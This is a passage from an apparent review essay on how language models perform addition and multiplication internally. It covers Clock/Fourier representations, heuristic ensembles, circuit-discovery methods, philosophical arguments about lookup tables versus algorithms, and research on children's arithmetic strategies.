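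The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68% and 70%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Those two models were also the least accurate, so they may have been close to guessing on the longer products. Bolton and colleagues also tried to fit the errors using the carry potential, but the fit was worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. The potential can reach 17 in a product of two-digit numbers but stays below 3 in a sum of three numbers. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, however, 64% and 85% of wrong digits were off by one, as expected if the model's estimate of size was slightly wrong.

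### A network that learned to multiply and one that did not

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The networks had two layers with four attention heads each. Both the problems and the answers had their digits in reverse order, so the networks wrote the units first and did not need to anticipate carries.

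With ordinary training on problems and answers, the network still got only about 1% of products right, as did a larger one with 12 layers. The smaller network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, then the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between, even though by then only errors on those digits were driving its training.

Bai and colleagues tested which input digits mattered by changing one at a time and measuring the effect on the answer's logits. In the failed network, the answer's middle digits did not respond properly to input digits they depend on. They attribute this to training, which led the network into a state it could not improve by small steps. This seems plausible because each digit of the answer is only the last digit of its column's total. If the network leaves out one product of digits, that last digit can be almost anything, so learning to include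 three of four products may improve its predictions little more than including none.

The same small network succeeded with a method called *implicit chain of thought*. At first, the training examples included written steps, which for 12×34 are 48 (12×4) and 360 (12×30), followed by the running sum 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. The network then got 100% of new four-digit products right without writing any steps.

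In this network's first layer, each attention head usually read two digits, one from each number, and stored information about the pair at an earlier token position. When the network wrote a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer retrieved this information for the pairs that digit depends on. For the hundreds digit, these are $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, along with the lower pairs that determine the carry. Probes could read the running total $t_k$ from this network much more accurately than from the failed one.

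The successful network also represented digits with Fourier features. In its last layer, the ten digits formed a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Attention heads combined two digits as a weighted sum of their vectors. This sum can preserve which two digits were combined, and later parts of the network can then compute their product.

If the failed network lacked the running totals, teaching it to produce them should help. Bai and colleagues trained a new network without written steps but added a second goal. Simple readouts from two attention heads in the second layer had to predict $t_k$ at every digit, and the network's total error was

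$$L = L_{\text{digits}} + \lambda L_{\text{totals}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second goal. This network got 99% of products right. The remedy supports the diagnosis, but it requires someone to know the right intermediate results and supply them during training. The researchers acknowledge that it is specific to this task.

Running totals can also matter when a model does write its steps. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a network with about 10.6 million parameters split 983×43 into products such as 900×40. It multiplied the single digits correctly and appended the right number of zeros, but gave 43,992 instead of 42,269. Its format required it to add as many as nine numbers without writing subtotals. It was nearly perfect at adding two numbers, but got none of the multi-digit products right on the strictest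 test. The researchers attribute the failures to the network having only six layers. That may be true for this format, but the two-layer network could combine many products when it wrote the lowest digit first and its training had taught it what to store.

A network trained on written steps can learn more than one method. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model on an Indonesian classroom method that works from left to right. The model first learned to follow the written procedure. Later in training, it also began to retrieve intermediate results without working through the steps. It got more than 80% of new problems right.

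### Is the long range part of multiplication?

Bai and colleagues describe the difficulty as long-range dependency, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. In March 2026, Wei replied in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that this distance comes from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

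To demonstrate this, Wei placed the products of binary digits in a two-dimensional grid. For 3×3, which is 11×11 in binary, all four products are 1. Sliding them diagonally into one column gives a 1 in the ones place, a 2 in the twos place and a 1 in the fours place. The 2 becomes 0 and 1 is carried to the fours place, which then holds 2. That 2 also becomes 0, and 1 is carried to the eights place. The result is 1001, or 9. Each step uses only a cell and its immediate neighbours.

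A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. It then multiplied every test pair correctly, at lengths up to 4,096 binary digits. Transformers given the same grid learned each single step perfectly, but failed on numbers longer than those in training when they had to apply the step repeatedly, so the better layout was not enough without a suitable network.

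The reply is right that multiplication doesn't have to involve long distances, but the small network had several advantages. Its grid already contained every product of two digits, its training showed it the correct next state at each step, and it took 4,106 steps to multiply the longest numbers. A language model reads numbers in a line and has a fixed number of layers in each forward pass, so it does have to relate digits that are far apart, even if multiplication itself doesn't require this.

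### Accuracy in current models

By mid-2026, several large models could multiply four-digit numbers without written steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) report accuracy of 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, 98.5% for GPT-5.5 and 96.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, but 71.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 33.2% for GPT-5.2. The tests were not designed to rank the models.

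Multiplying long numbers remains difficult for many models. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) scores the size of a problem by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of nonzero digits, which gives 64 for two four-digit numbers without zeros. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50% at a score of about 53, and GPT-5.4's at about 69. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to 100, but it produced at least ten times as much output as the other models. It began to fail only at around 360, the score for 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970.

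Written reasoning and tools remove most of these failures in everyday use. For example, a model that writes out each partial product and subtotal never has to work out a middle digit in one pass.

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues suggested that improving arithmetic in language models might require fundamental changes to training or architecture. The recent scores don't refute this, because companies have changed how they train models and rarely publish the details. But the scores show that large language models can get nearly all four-digit products right without writing out steps. By 2025, Bai and colleagues could already cite a two-billion-parameter model that had reached 95% after ordinary further training, so the failure of their small networks did not reflect a limit of transformers in general.

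High accuracy is consistent with several methods, including a lookup table. A table of all 81 million products of two four-digit numbers would take about 2.2 billion bits. At one bit per parameter, that would use less than 1% of Qwen3.5-397B's parameters. Ordinary text is unlikely to have contained nearly all of those products, but developers could have generated many of them for training. The model might instead have learned something like the small network's stored pairs and running totals, or a large enough set of heuristics.

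### Missing entries, broken steps or outvoted rules

The errors seem least consistent with gaps in a table of complete answers. If the answer to 246+155 were simply missing from the table, it shouldn't matter whether the tens digits add up to 9. Nor would a missing product explain why the model's answer is nearly the right size or has a tens digit that is correctly odd or even. The errors could still occur in a model that stores pieces of calculations. It could store 6×9=54 and still fail to combine it with the other products, the kind of failure the tiny transformer showed with 983×43.

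Some of the errors in written working come from following a procedure but skipping a step. Balter and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3-VL models on worked examples of particular multiplication methods. This made the models worse, and their recurring mistake was to leave out a partial product, which is the result of skipping a step in the procedure.

Errors made without written steps are harder to explain this way. A procedure that ignored every carry from beyond the next column would get the hundreds digit wrong in all sums like 246+155, yet Mistral gets 77% of those digits right. The procedure would need a carry step that sometimes fails, and fails more often when the columns to the right are near the threshold for carrying. That is possible, but such a step would estimate the carry instead of computing it exactly, as column addition does.

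Partial rules account for more of these errors. A rule for size and a rule for odd and even can both be right while the digit is wrong, because several digits can satisfy both rules. A noisy carry can also make the model choose the wrong one of two neighbouring digits. But to show that the right digit lost to a candidate with more support, researchers would have to measure each candidate's support inside the model, as Nikankin and colleagues partly did for short problems. Bolton and colleagues propose patching and probing experiments on Qwen's odd and even digits, which could test whether the model still represents a digit's parity when it no longer represents the exact digit.

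## Whether the heuristics add up to an algorithm

Partial rules could explain many of the mistakes models make with long numbers, but a set of partial rules might still amount to an algorithm when it works. Researchers who studied short sums, in some of the same models, disagree. In October 2024, Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models used "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". Four months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B all add by the Clock method, and took this as striking evidence that models learn complex mathematical algorithms from ordinary text.

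Each side can partly accommodate the other's results. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as one part of a mechanism that includes many other kinds of rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock method may be one of several methods that a model combines. Ameisen and colleagues, who found heuristics in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method.

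*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, still defends the algorithmic reading, crediting Llama-3.1-8B with a "truly general and reliable algorithm" for addition. It cites *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin and colleagues, as part of its evidence that large models represent numbers on several circles.

### The same neurons as rules and as circles

Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(2\pi(s-5)/10)$, where $s$ is the sum, and the neuron responds only when that input is above 0.5. It then responds to sums ending in 4, 5 or 6. A researcher who plots its activity will probably call it a heuristic about last digits, while one who applies a Fourier transform will call it part of the period-10 circle, and both descriptions are correct.

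Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how far this goes in GPT-J. They modelled the input to each of the 4,587 most influential neurons as

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left( c_t\, t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t} \cos\frac{2\pi (t - d_{T,t})}{T} \right)$$

which has 27 adjustable numbers ($c$ and $d$) per neuron. When they gave the neurons these fitted inputs and held all other neurons at their averages, GPT-J did about 75% as well as it did with the real inputs. So waves describe most of what these neurons respond to.

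The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B show how narrow rules can combine to produce a circular representation. When the model works out the time four hours after 18:00, each neuron writes a small vector in the plane of one circle. The vectors for each period add up to one that points to the position of 22 on that period's circle, so no neuron has to add two angles. One of the period-5 neurons multiplies two readings, one that responds to starting hours divisible by 5 and one that responds to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. Alone, this is a rule about one pair of remainders, much like Haiku's feature for 6 and 9.

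*Modular Arithmetic* similarly suggests that heuristic neurons are pieces of larger circuits for single digits, but this is based on an informal look at the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit position in each of ten layers.

This reconciliation works well for rules about remainders and last digits. However, it doesn't confirm the Clock method, because neurons that stored the right position for each of the 25 pairs of remainders would produce the same total.

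### One scheme behind many small networks

McCracken and colleagues addressed a similar dispute about small networks trained only on modular addition. Earlier researchers had described several different algorithms in these networks, including Clock and Pizza. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one a function of the first number and the other a function of the second.

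Such a neuron favours a set of answers. On a cycle of 66 numbers, a wave with 11 peaks can peak at every sixth number, and so pick out all the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. Mathematicians call this set a *coset*. On a cycle of 67, the peaks cannot all fall on whole numbers, so a wave that peaks at 20 is almost as high at 14 and 26, and slightly lower at 8 and 32. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. They prove that a first-layer neuron of this kind responds on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer.

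That is nearly the definition of a heuristic, a partial rule that favours a set of answers without settling on one. Yet McCracken and colleagues call the combined process an *abstract algorithm*, meaning a template that leaves the details open. Their example is breadth-first search, which explores a network of points one level at a time and is the same method whether a program stores its data in a linked list or a queue. In their template for addition, there are several waves with random frequencies, the neurons for each wave pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the model adds up their support for each answer.

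They also calculate how many frequencies are enough. If the cycle has $n$ numbers and the network uses $m$ random frequencies, the correct answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ when

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

A cycle of 113 needs 6 frequencies to give a lead of a tenth of the maximum score ($\delta = 0.1$) with 90% probability. A cycle 100 times as long needs only 9, while a table of all pairs would have to be 10,000 times as large.

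A set of heuristics can add up to an algorithm, and in these networks it does, because one formula generates all the rules and a theorem shows how many are enough. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons with fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of networks, although the later layers of transformers needed additional waves in $a+b$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later found the shared shapes in such networks by treating all the neurons that have the same frequency as a single object instead of interpreting them one at a time.

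This is harder to apply to language models because ordinary sums also need rules about size, which modular addition doesn't. Nikankin and colleagues also found the rules they list for Llama 3 by looking at neurons, not by deriving them from a formula that could generate the remaining rules.

### Rules that don't fit on a circle

Some of Haiku's features don't seem to belong to any circle. Ameisen and colleagues found features for numbers that start with 9 or with 95, and say that Fourier terms cannot describe them. They must mean that a few waves cannot, since enough waves can reproduce any pattern on a finite list of numbers. The numbers from 90 to 99 form a single arc on the period-100 circle, but the numbers below 1,000 that start with 9 also include 9 itself and 900 to 999, and a few regular waves won't fit groups of 1, 10 and 100 numbers.

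They also mention a feature that promotes "simple numbers", such as small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others like 360. This looks more like a record of which numbers people often write than a step in addition. Nikankin and colleagues also found rules that are hard to place on a circle, such as those for identical operands or for a few unrelated division results.

A model could therefore use circles for some of the computation and other rules for the rest. In GPT-J, circles may account for most of two-digit addition, since the helix had 86% of the real vector's effect. It is unclear what explains the remainder, or the quarter missing from the neuron fits. Non-periodic rules might, but so might details of periodic rules that a simple formula leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues raise the opposite possibility for Haiku, that some of its less important, roughly periodic features are artifacts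 of how the model represents numbers.

A mixture is probably the safest description of the current evidence, but also the least informative, because nearly any result would fit it until someone measures how much each part contributes.

### An exact method with limited precision

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the Clock method imprecise on a single circle, because the numbers next to the correct answer score almost as high. But the correct answer still scores highest, so the small gap causes errors only because a network's internal values are noisy. A model could therefore follow an exact method and still make mistakes.

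GPT-J's tendency to miss by exactly 10 fits this reading, and so do Qwen3-4B's carry errors, which are most common when the carry potential is close to a whole number. Other results fit less well. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested had more trouble with larger numbers, although 12 and 92 are at the same point on a circle with period 10. The part of the helix that represents size might be less precise for large numbers. When Feucht and colleagues disabled all the MLP neurons in layer 18 except the 28 they had identified, the additional mistakes were mostly on sums of two large numbers. The researchers suspect that they had missed neurons with longer periods.

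Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J's vectors for numbers up to 360 and found a sharp break at 100 in the direction of greatest variation, which implies that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A method that fits sums of two-digit numbers may therefore not extend to larger ones. If each range needs its own version, the model's arithmetic is closer to a collection of methods than to one exact method.

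Limited precision is also too easy an explanation for the errors, because any procedure that sometimes gives wrong answers can be described as an exact method plus noise. That includes an ensemble of heuristics that sometimes gives the right answer too little support. The explanation is useful only if researchers can measure the noise separately and use it to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

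### What a procedure needs to count as an algorithm

Part of the disagreement is about the word. In a trivial sense every forward pass follows an algorithm, because the network applies the same weights in the same order each time. That would make a memorized table an algorithm too, so the dispute must be about some stricter requirement. Four are plausible:

| Requirement | Column addition | Table of two-digit sums | Ensembles in language models |
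|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for every input | Yes, at any length | Yes, up to 99 | Haiku: yes, up to 99. Llama3-8B: no |
| Fixed order of steps | Yes | Yes, a single step | Between layers, but not within one |
| Explicit intermediate results | Yes, digits and carries | No | Yes, such as last digit and rough size |
| Short description | Yes | No | In outline, but not neuron by neuron |

**Correctness** is the requirement that Nikankin and colleagues rely on when they contrast Llama3-8B's mistakes with the robustness of a genuine algorithm. Whether a model meets it depends on the domain. Haiku's ensemble of heuristics correctly adds two numbers up to 99, as a lookup table would. Nikankin and colleagues also argue that no heuristic is likely to generalize to every arithmetic result, which is true of a single heuristic but may not be true of several combined. The small networks of McCracken and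 colleagues are always right even though no neuron determines the answer alone.

The apparent lack of a fixed order of steps is a weak reason to deny that the heuristics form an algorithm. The model's layers act in sequence, and only the neurons within a layer act simultaneously. Computer chips also compute many carries in parallel, and they are still considered to follow an algorithm.

Researchers seem to disagree most about intermediate results. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider a helix for $a+b$ compelling evidence that a model uses the Clock method, because the helix is central to that method. Ameisen and colleagues contrast Haiku's heuristics with "a coherent procedural program with a single confident output". Haiku does have definite intermediate results, such as "the sum ends in 5", but they are partial and the model combines them late. Column addition also produces its answer one digit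 at a time, so the lack of an early complete answer doesn't seem to settle whether Haiku's heuristics form an algorithm.

In outline, the model puts the numbers on four circles and a line, combines them, and chooses the best match. That description is short, but an accurate description of the network is much longer. The fits for GPT-J use 27 numbers for each of 4,587 neurons, or about 124,000 in all, which is more than the 10,000 entries in a table of the same sums. The comparison is a little unfair, because the fits describe how the model gets its answers and a table only lists them. Still, the outline is short partly because it leaves out much of what the neurons do. In the small networks, though, the short template accounts for nearly everything.

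The ensemble in a language model is therefore an algorithm by some reasonable standards and not by others. For deciding how far to trust a model on new sums, the most useful standard is that the procedure has a short description and gives correct answers over a stated range. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* draws this kind of conclusion about Llama-3.1-8B, arguing that one can expect the model to handle unseen examples of addition in its various forms as long as the shared circuit controls the output.

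Calling these heuristics an algorithm is too generous. In tests by Feucht and colleagues, the model got only about 95% of sums of numbers up to 100 right. It also failed when explicitly asked to do modular addition with cycles of 7, 12 or 24. The model may make the mistake after the addition, as it often does with months, but a user would still get a wrong answer.

### Why looking inside doesn't settle it

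Some of these standards depend on facts about the network, such as how many steps it takes, that different tools measure differently. To study the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues built two replacements for their 18-layer model. In one, each feature could write to every later layer, and the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps. In the other, each feature stood in for part of a single layer, and the average was 3.7 steps. The second replacement contained a chain of seven features that all meant "Copenhagen", which the first merged into features of layer 1. Merging makes the diagram easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that the original model may work through the whole chain.

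Different methods also identify different neurons as important. *Modular Arithmetic* ranks neurons by how well their activity separates groups of problems, such as those with 7+1 in the units column from those with other pairs of digits. A neuron can score well just by carrying information, whether or not the model uses it. Nikankin and colleagues rank neurons by how much patching them changes the answer. This difference probably explains much of why *Modular Arithmetic* includes about 60% of the neurons in each layer, while Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5%.

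The two methods also give different impressions of how much addition and subtraction share. In *Modular Arithmetic*, the top 100 neurons for each digit position overlapped by only 9 to 20% between the two operations, which suggests separate machinery. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 55% of the neurons important for one operation were also important for at least one other. That suggests a good deal of sharing, though the two measures aren't equivalent.

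The circuit also depends on the choice of prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that the usual methods average over all the prompts in a dataset and return one circuit, even if the model handles some prompts differently from others. To show this, they mixed sums with questions that list the object in each of several boxes and then ask what one box contains. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for sums had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for box questions scored 0.12 on sums. Yet one circuit found from an equal mixture scored 0.92 on sums, the same as the circuit found from sums alone, and 0.70 on the box questions.

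The mixed circuit mostly combined the other two. It shared 15% of its connections with only the circuit for sums, 55% with only the circuit for boxes, and 28% with both. A faithful circuit for addition could therefore also combine two methods, such as one for sums with carries and another for sums without.

Some evidence suggests that addition is more uniform than this. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for different versions of the same task. Of five pairs of arithmetic datasets, three had circuits that worked in both directions and two had circuits that worked in only one. Across all four tasks and three models, only 43 of 136 pairs worked in both directions. Naganna and colleagues also found neurons shared between symbols, word problems and code, which suggests some uniformity.

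It is difficult to distinguish the two accounts by ablation because both predict that some components can compensate for the loss of others. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled the neurons for one heuristic, Llama3-8B kept most of its accuracy on average, which seems to favour an ensemble. But several circles in the Clock algorithm can also compensate for one another. In its calculation for 36+59 with equal weights, the score for 95 exceeds those for 85 and 105 by 0.19, and removing the circle with period 2, 5 or 10 doesn't change that margin. Removing one of these circles could therefore appear to have no effect, as could removing a redundant heuristic.

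In their study of lengths and weights, Sasaki and colleagues say that heuristics explain the models' behaviour better than the other accounts they compared. They also say that their methods do not identify a unique algorithm or rule out exact computation.

### Predicting errors in advance

A better test would be to fit each account on one range of numbers and use it to predict a model's mistakes on another. Llama 3 is a good candidate because it writes every answer up to 999 as one token. Researchers could fit the circles and measure their noise on sums of numbers up to 200. On the same sums, they could label the heuristic neurons and measure how much each one supports every candidate answer, including the wrong ones. Before running the model on sums of larger numbers, they would record each account's predictions of which sums the model will get wrong and what answers it will give instead.

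If the model follows the Clock method with some noise, most mistakes should be off by 10 or 100, and the error rate should repeat from one hundred to the next or change smoothly with the size of the numbers. If it relies on separately learned heuristics, mistakes should cluster where those heuristics only weakly support the correct answer, for example near the edges of the ranges that neurons respond to. Two sums with the same last two digits could then have very different error rates. If the model combines the two, the Clock method should predict most mistakes, with exceptions around particular numbers such as 360.

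Existing results fall just short of such a test. Wen and colleagues estimated the noise in Qwen3-4B's carries from the same mistakes that the noise was supposed to explain. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that numbers they had left out when fitting the helix still fell in the expected places, but this tested how the model represents numbers, not the answers it gives. If a description fitted on small sums also predicted mistakes on larger ones, we would have a good case for calling it the model's algorithm, even though the model isn't always right. If each new range of numbers needed new rules, "bag of heuristics" would be the better name.

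## What the findings do to the argument from behaviour

The argument from success on new sums fails whether or not an ensemble of heuristics can be an algorithm. Its first premise is that a correct answer must come from either a stored answer to the whole sum or an algorithm for addition. Some ensembles may count as algorithms, such as those in the small networks for modular addition, but a model can also get many new sums right with an ensemble that doesn't count as one.

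### How an ensemble passes a test on new sums

Suppose a model learns to add from a random sample of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so the sample soon includes all of them. On average, this takes

$$100\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \ldots + \frac{1}{100}\right) \approx 519$$

sums, which leaves about 95% of the 10,000 unseen. The model could store the last digit of the answer for each pair, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do for 6 and 9. It would also have to estimate sums to within 5, but it could learn this without 36+59 itself, because sums such as 35+59 and 37+58 are about the same size.

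Such a model can correctly answer 36+59 the first time it receives it by looking up the final digit, 5, in a small table and estimating the rest. An experimenter who knows that the sum was missing from the training data can conclude that the model did not retrieve a stored 95, but not that it must have followed an algorithm. Its estimates may be poor for numbers much larger than those in the sample. Premise 1 treats lookup and computation as alternatives, but the model used both to get this answer.

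Whether a sum is new therefore depends on the mechanism. If a model has seen 16+29 but not 36+59, the second sum is new to a table of whole sums, but a table of last digits uses the same entry for both. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar problem for tests of whether models can track what people believe. Changing the names in a familiar story may not be enough to rule out memorization, and it is unclear how much would have to change. The answer is clearer for addition, because a complete table of last digits covers the last digit of every sum in base 10. A test has to use larger numbers or another base to go beyond what the partial heuristics already cover.

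Testing more sums can expose a set of heuristics only if it sometimes gives wrong answers. A model that is right 97% of the time, as Llama3-8B was, would get 100 random sums in a row right only about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$), so an unbroken run of 100 is some evidence for a more accurate method. But Haiku gets all 10,000 sums right, and the features that Anthropic traced for 36+59 are heuristics. If Haiku adds the other pairs in the same way, no number of two-digit sums would distinguish it from a machine that does column addition.

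### What the argument still proves

With the missing option included, the argument runs:

1. A correct answer comes from a stored answer to the whole sum, an algorithm, an ensemble of heuristics, or a mixture of these.
2. The model answered these sums correctly, and stored answers to whole sums cannot explain its success.
3. So for at least some of the sums, the model used an algorithm, an ensemble or a mixture.

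This conclusion is still useful. It means that the model uses something that many sums have in common and isn't just reproducing memorized text, and anyone can establish it without access to the model's weights. GPT-3's results on three-digit sums supported this conclusion in 2020, but they did not show that GPT-3 carried digits, that one method produced all its answers, or that it would add longer numbers correctly.

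Longer numbers make a better test because they also rule out some ensembles. To add two ten-digit numbers from an estimate and a last digit, a model would need an estimate within 5 of a sum in the billions. But an ensemble could produce the answer one digit at a time, with rules for each column and a rough estimate of the carry. That method is weakest when a carry has to pass through columns whose digits add up to 9, which random problems rarely test. Three given columns all add up to 9 in only one random sum in a thousand. Sums such as 44,444,445+55,555,555 are a better test because a single carry runs through every column. If a model got such sums right at every length, an ensemble would be much less plausible.

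If the model got unfamiliar problems wrong, it would be harder to say why. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. They agree that the tutor might reasonably suspect cheating or memorization, but warn that a system can have an ability and still fail for an unrelated reason. For example, models often failed to count the r's in "strawberry" because they receive tokens instead of letters. The story leaves out a student who estimates the size of the answer and checks the last digit. This student would do very well on a multiple-choice test that offers 84, 85, 94 and 95 for 36+59.

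### A wider meaning for "computation"

A defender of the original conclusion can reply that an ensemble of heuristics also computes. On this view, computation is any process that uses the structure of the problem, such as the last digits of the numbers and their sizes. Premise 1 is then nearly true again, because a model that reliably answers sums it hasn't stored must be using some relation between them and other sums. The conclusion still rules out the idea that language models only repeat their training data, and that may be all many people mean when they say that models compute.

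Grzankowski and colleagues offer some support for this reply. They argue that we can describe a system at several levels at once. An account of someone's neurons doesn't obviously compete with an account of their reasons. Similarly, "it only predicts the next token" doesn't obviously compete with "it is reasoning", since predicting what comes after "2+2=" is itself an arithmetic task. By the same argument, a model that uses heuristics could also be adding.

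The wider meaning makes the conclusion easier to defend, but less follows from it. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that psychological explanations can be more informative than descriptions of matrix multiplication, because they predict what a system will do on other tasks. When we say that a person can add, we expect them to manage longer numbers and longer lists of numbers. Llama-3-8B could add two three-digit numbers but usually failed with six. In the wide sense it may have been computing both times, so we can no longer tell from the word which problems the model can solve. The original conclusion did support a prediction, because anyone who can follow column addition for two numbers can add six by adding them one after another.

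The wider meaning doesn't establish that a model understands addition either. A pupil can know that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5 without knowing why. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz set a higher standard, "principled understanding", which a model meets when it stops relying on memorized cases and finds a compact procedure that connects them. They think the small network for modular addition met this standard, since it replaced its memorized answers with a method that worked for every pair of numbers. But they describe ordinary addition in language models as a "bag of tricks" that together produce the answer.

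### Whether the parts are just memorized

A sceptic can argue the opposite. Perhaps the model memorized that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, roughly where each number lies, and how much weight to give each rule. Then the ensemble is only a more compact version of Block's table, memorized in smaller pieces.

The model may well have memorized the pieces. But each entry in Block's table covers one conversation up to one point and has no effect on any other, whereas the model's entry for 6 and 9 contributes to 100 different sums and doesn't determine the answer to any of them by itself. The model still has to combine it with information about size, and for most sums it may never have seen that combination. Levesque's pamphlet also contains a small table, yet he counts someone who has memorized it as able to add.

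In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) defends a strict reading of Block's example, in which the table must list every possible exchange. He imagines a judge who gives his name as Pradeep and later asks the program to repeat it. The table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A programmer would want to use a single branch and store the name in memory, but the program would then no longer be Block's machine. People may call such devices tricks, but McDermott replies that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". He estimates that the full table would need about $10^{17{,}500}$ nodes, and he sees no plausible short list of tricks that could replace it.

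McDermott is discussing hour-long conversations, so he can reasonably doubt that anything simple lies between an exhaustive table and real progress in artificial intelligence. For two-digit addition, a fairly short list of tricks can replace the table. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, and knowing the last digit of the answer for each pair, along with a good enough estimate of the sum's size, is enough to get all 10,000 sums right. Researchers have found such tricks in several language models.

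McDermott's main argument is that no sharp line separates trivial mechanisms from nontrivial ones. It relies on how compilers, the programs that prepare code for a computer to run, rewrite code to make it faster. In a version for addition, a program adds 3 and 6 by starting at 6 and counting up three times. If the program will only receive single digits, a compiler can replace the general counting loop with a separate instruction for each case, such as "if the smaller number is 3, count up three times". It can then work out the results in advance, so the instruction becomes "if the numbers are 3 and 6, write 9". Once it has done this for all 100 pairs, the program is a lookup table.

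None of these steps changes the program's answers, and none takes intelligence to carry out. McDermott proves that similar steps could turn a program that talks like a person into Block's table, as long as the conversation has a time limit. He finds no step at which an intelligent program would plausibly stop being intelligent, and concludes that nobody can dismiss the table as unintelligent merely because it is a table.

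The philosophers Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson objected that someone who can find square roots only by looking them up doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott replies that they are treating one part of a computer as a person and asking what that person knows. Computers look things up at many levels, even when they run programs that nobody would call lookup tables. The same reply works against the sceptic about language models. One of Haiku's features retrieves the last digit for 6 and 9, but it doesn't follow that Haiku as a whole is like a pupil reading answers from a card.

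This doesn't restore the original conclusion, however. McDermott starts with a program that already has an ability and asks whether rewriting removes it. Language models don't acquire their heuristics by rewriting a program that can add, so his argument gives us no reason to think that an ensemble has inherited the ability. The rewriting also reduces the range of sums the program can do, since the counting program can add 12 and 30 but the table of single digits can't. McDermott accepts a similar limit for his rewritten program, which has the same intelligence as the original but a shorter lifespan. If we want to know whether a model will get the next, longer sum right, this lost range matters more than whether its mechanism seems trivial.

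### People mix methods too

The exclusion argument seems natural partly because we use it for people. If a child gets sums right that nobody has taught her, we assume she has learned how to add. But people rarely use just one method to add, and psychologists have inferred the wrong method from people's answers.

In the 1970s and 1980s, many psychologists believed that children in the first two grades of school add by counting up from the larger number. For 3+6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". The time a child takes should then increase in a straight line with the smaller number, since that is the number of counts. Times from groups of children in Europe and North America fitted this prediction. In a test described in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) and carried out a year earlier, Siegler also recorded what the children said they had done on each problem. The times averaged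 over all problems fitted the counting model, but the children reported five different methods, and most used at least three.

The children reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of problems. On those problems, the counting model explained 86% of the variation in their solution times. On problems where they reported another method, the model always explained less than 40%. The children's reports were therefore mostly believable, and the model's good fit to the average times had hidden a mixture of methods.

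Other evidence suggests that people keep several methods. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun studied how third and fifth graders solved sums such as 34+68. The children used nine strategies, and individual fifth graders used more of them than individual third graders. The children were adding methods as they got older rather than replacing them with a single algorithm.

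Adults take longer over 9+6 than over 3+4. Psychologists used to explain this by assuming that adults always recall the answer and that larger sums are harder to recall. Later studies found that much of the difference arises because adults calculate more often when the sum is greater than 10. Researchers still disagree about the smallest sums. Some think that adults who say they remembered the answer were counting too quickly to notice.

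People may have something like Haiku's separate paths for size and exact digits. In 1999, Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues taught bilingual volunteers sums in one of their languages. The volunteers later gave exact answers faster in that language, but the language made no difference when they only had to choose an approximate answer. Exact addition thus seems to rely on language in a way that approximation doesn't. Spelke told MIT News that a basic ability to approximate appears very early, since even young infants can tell many objects from few. She did not yet know whether the approximation people learn later builds on this ability.

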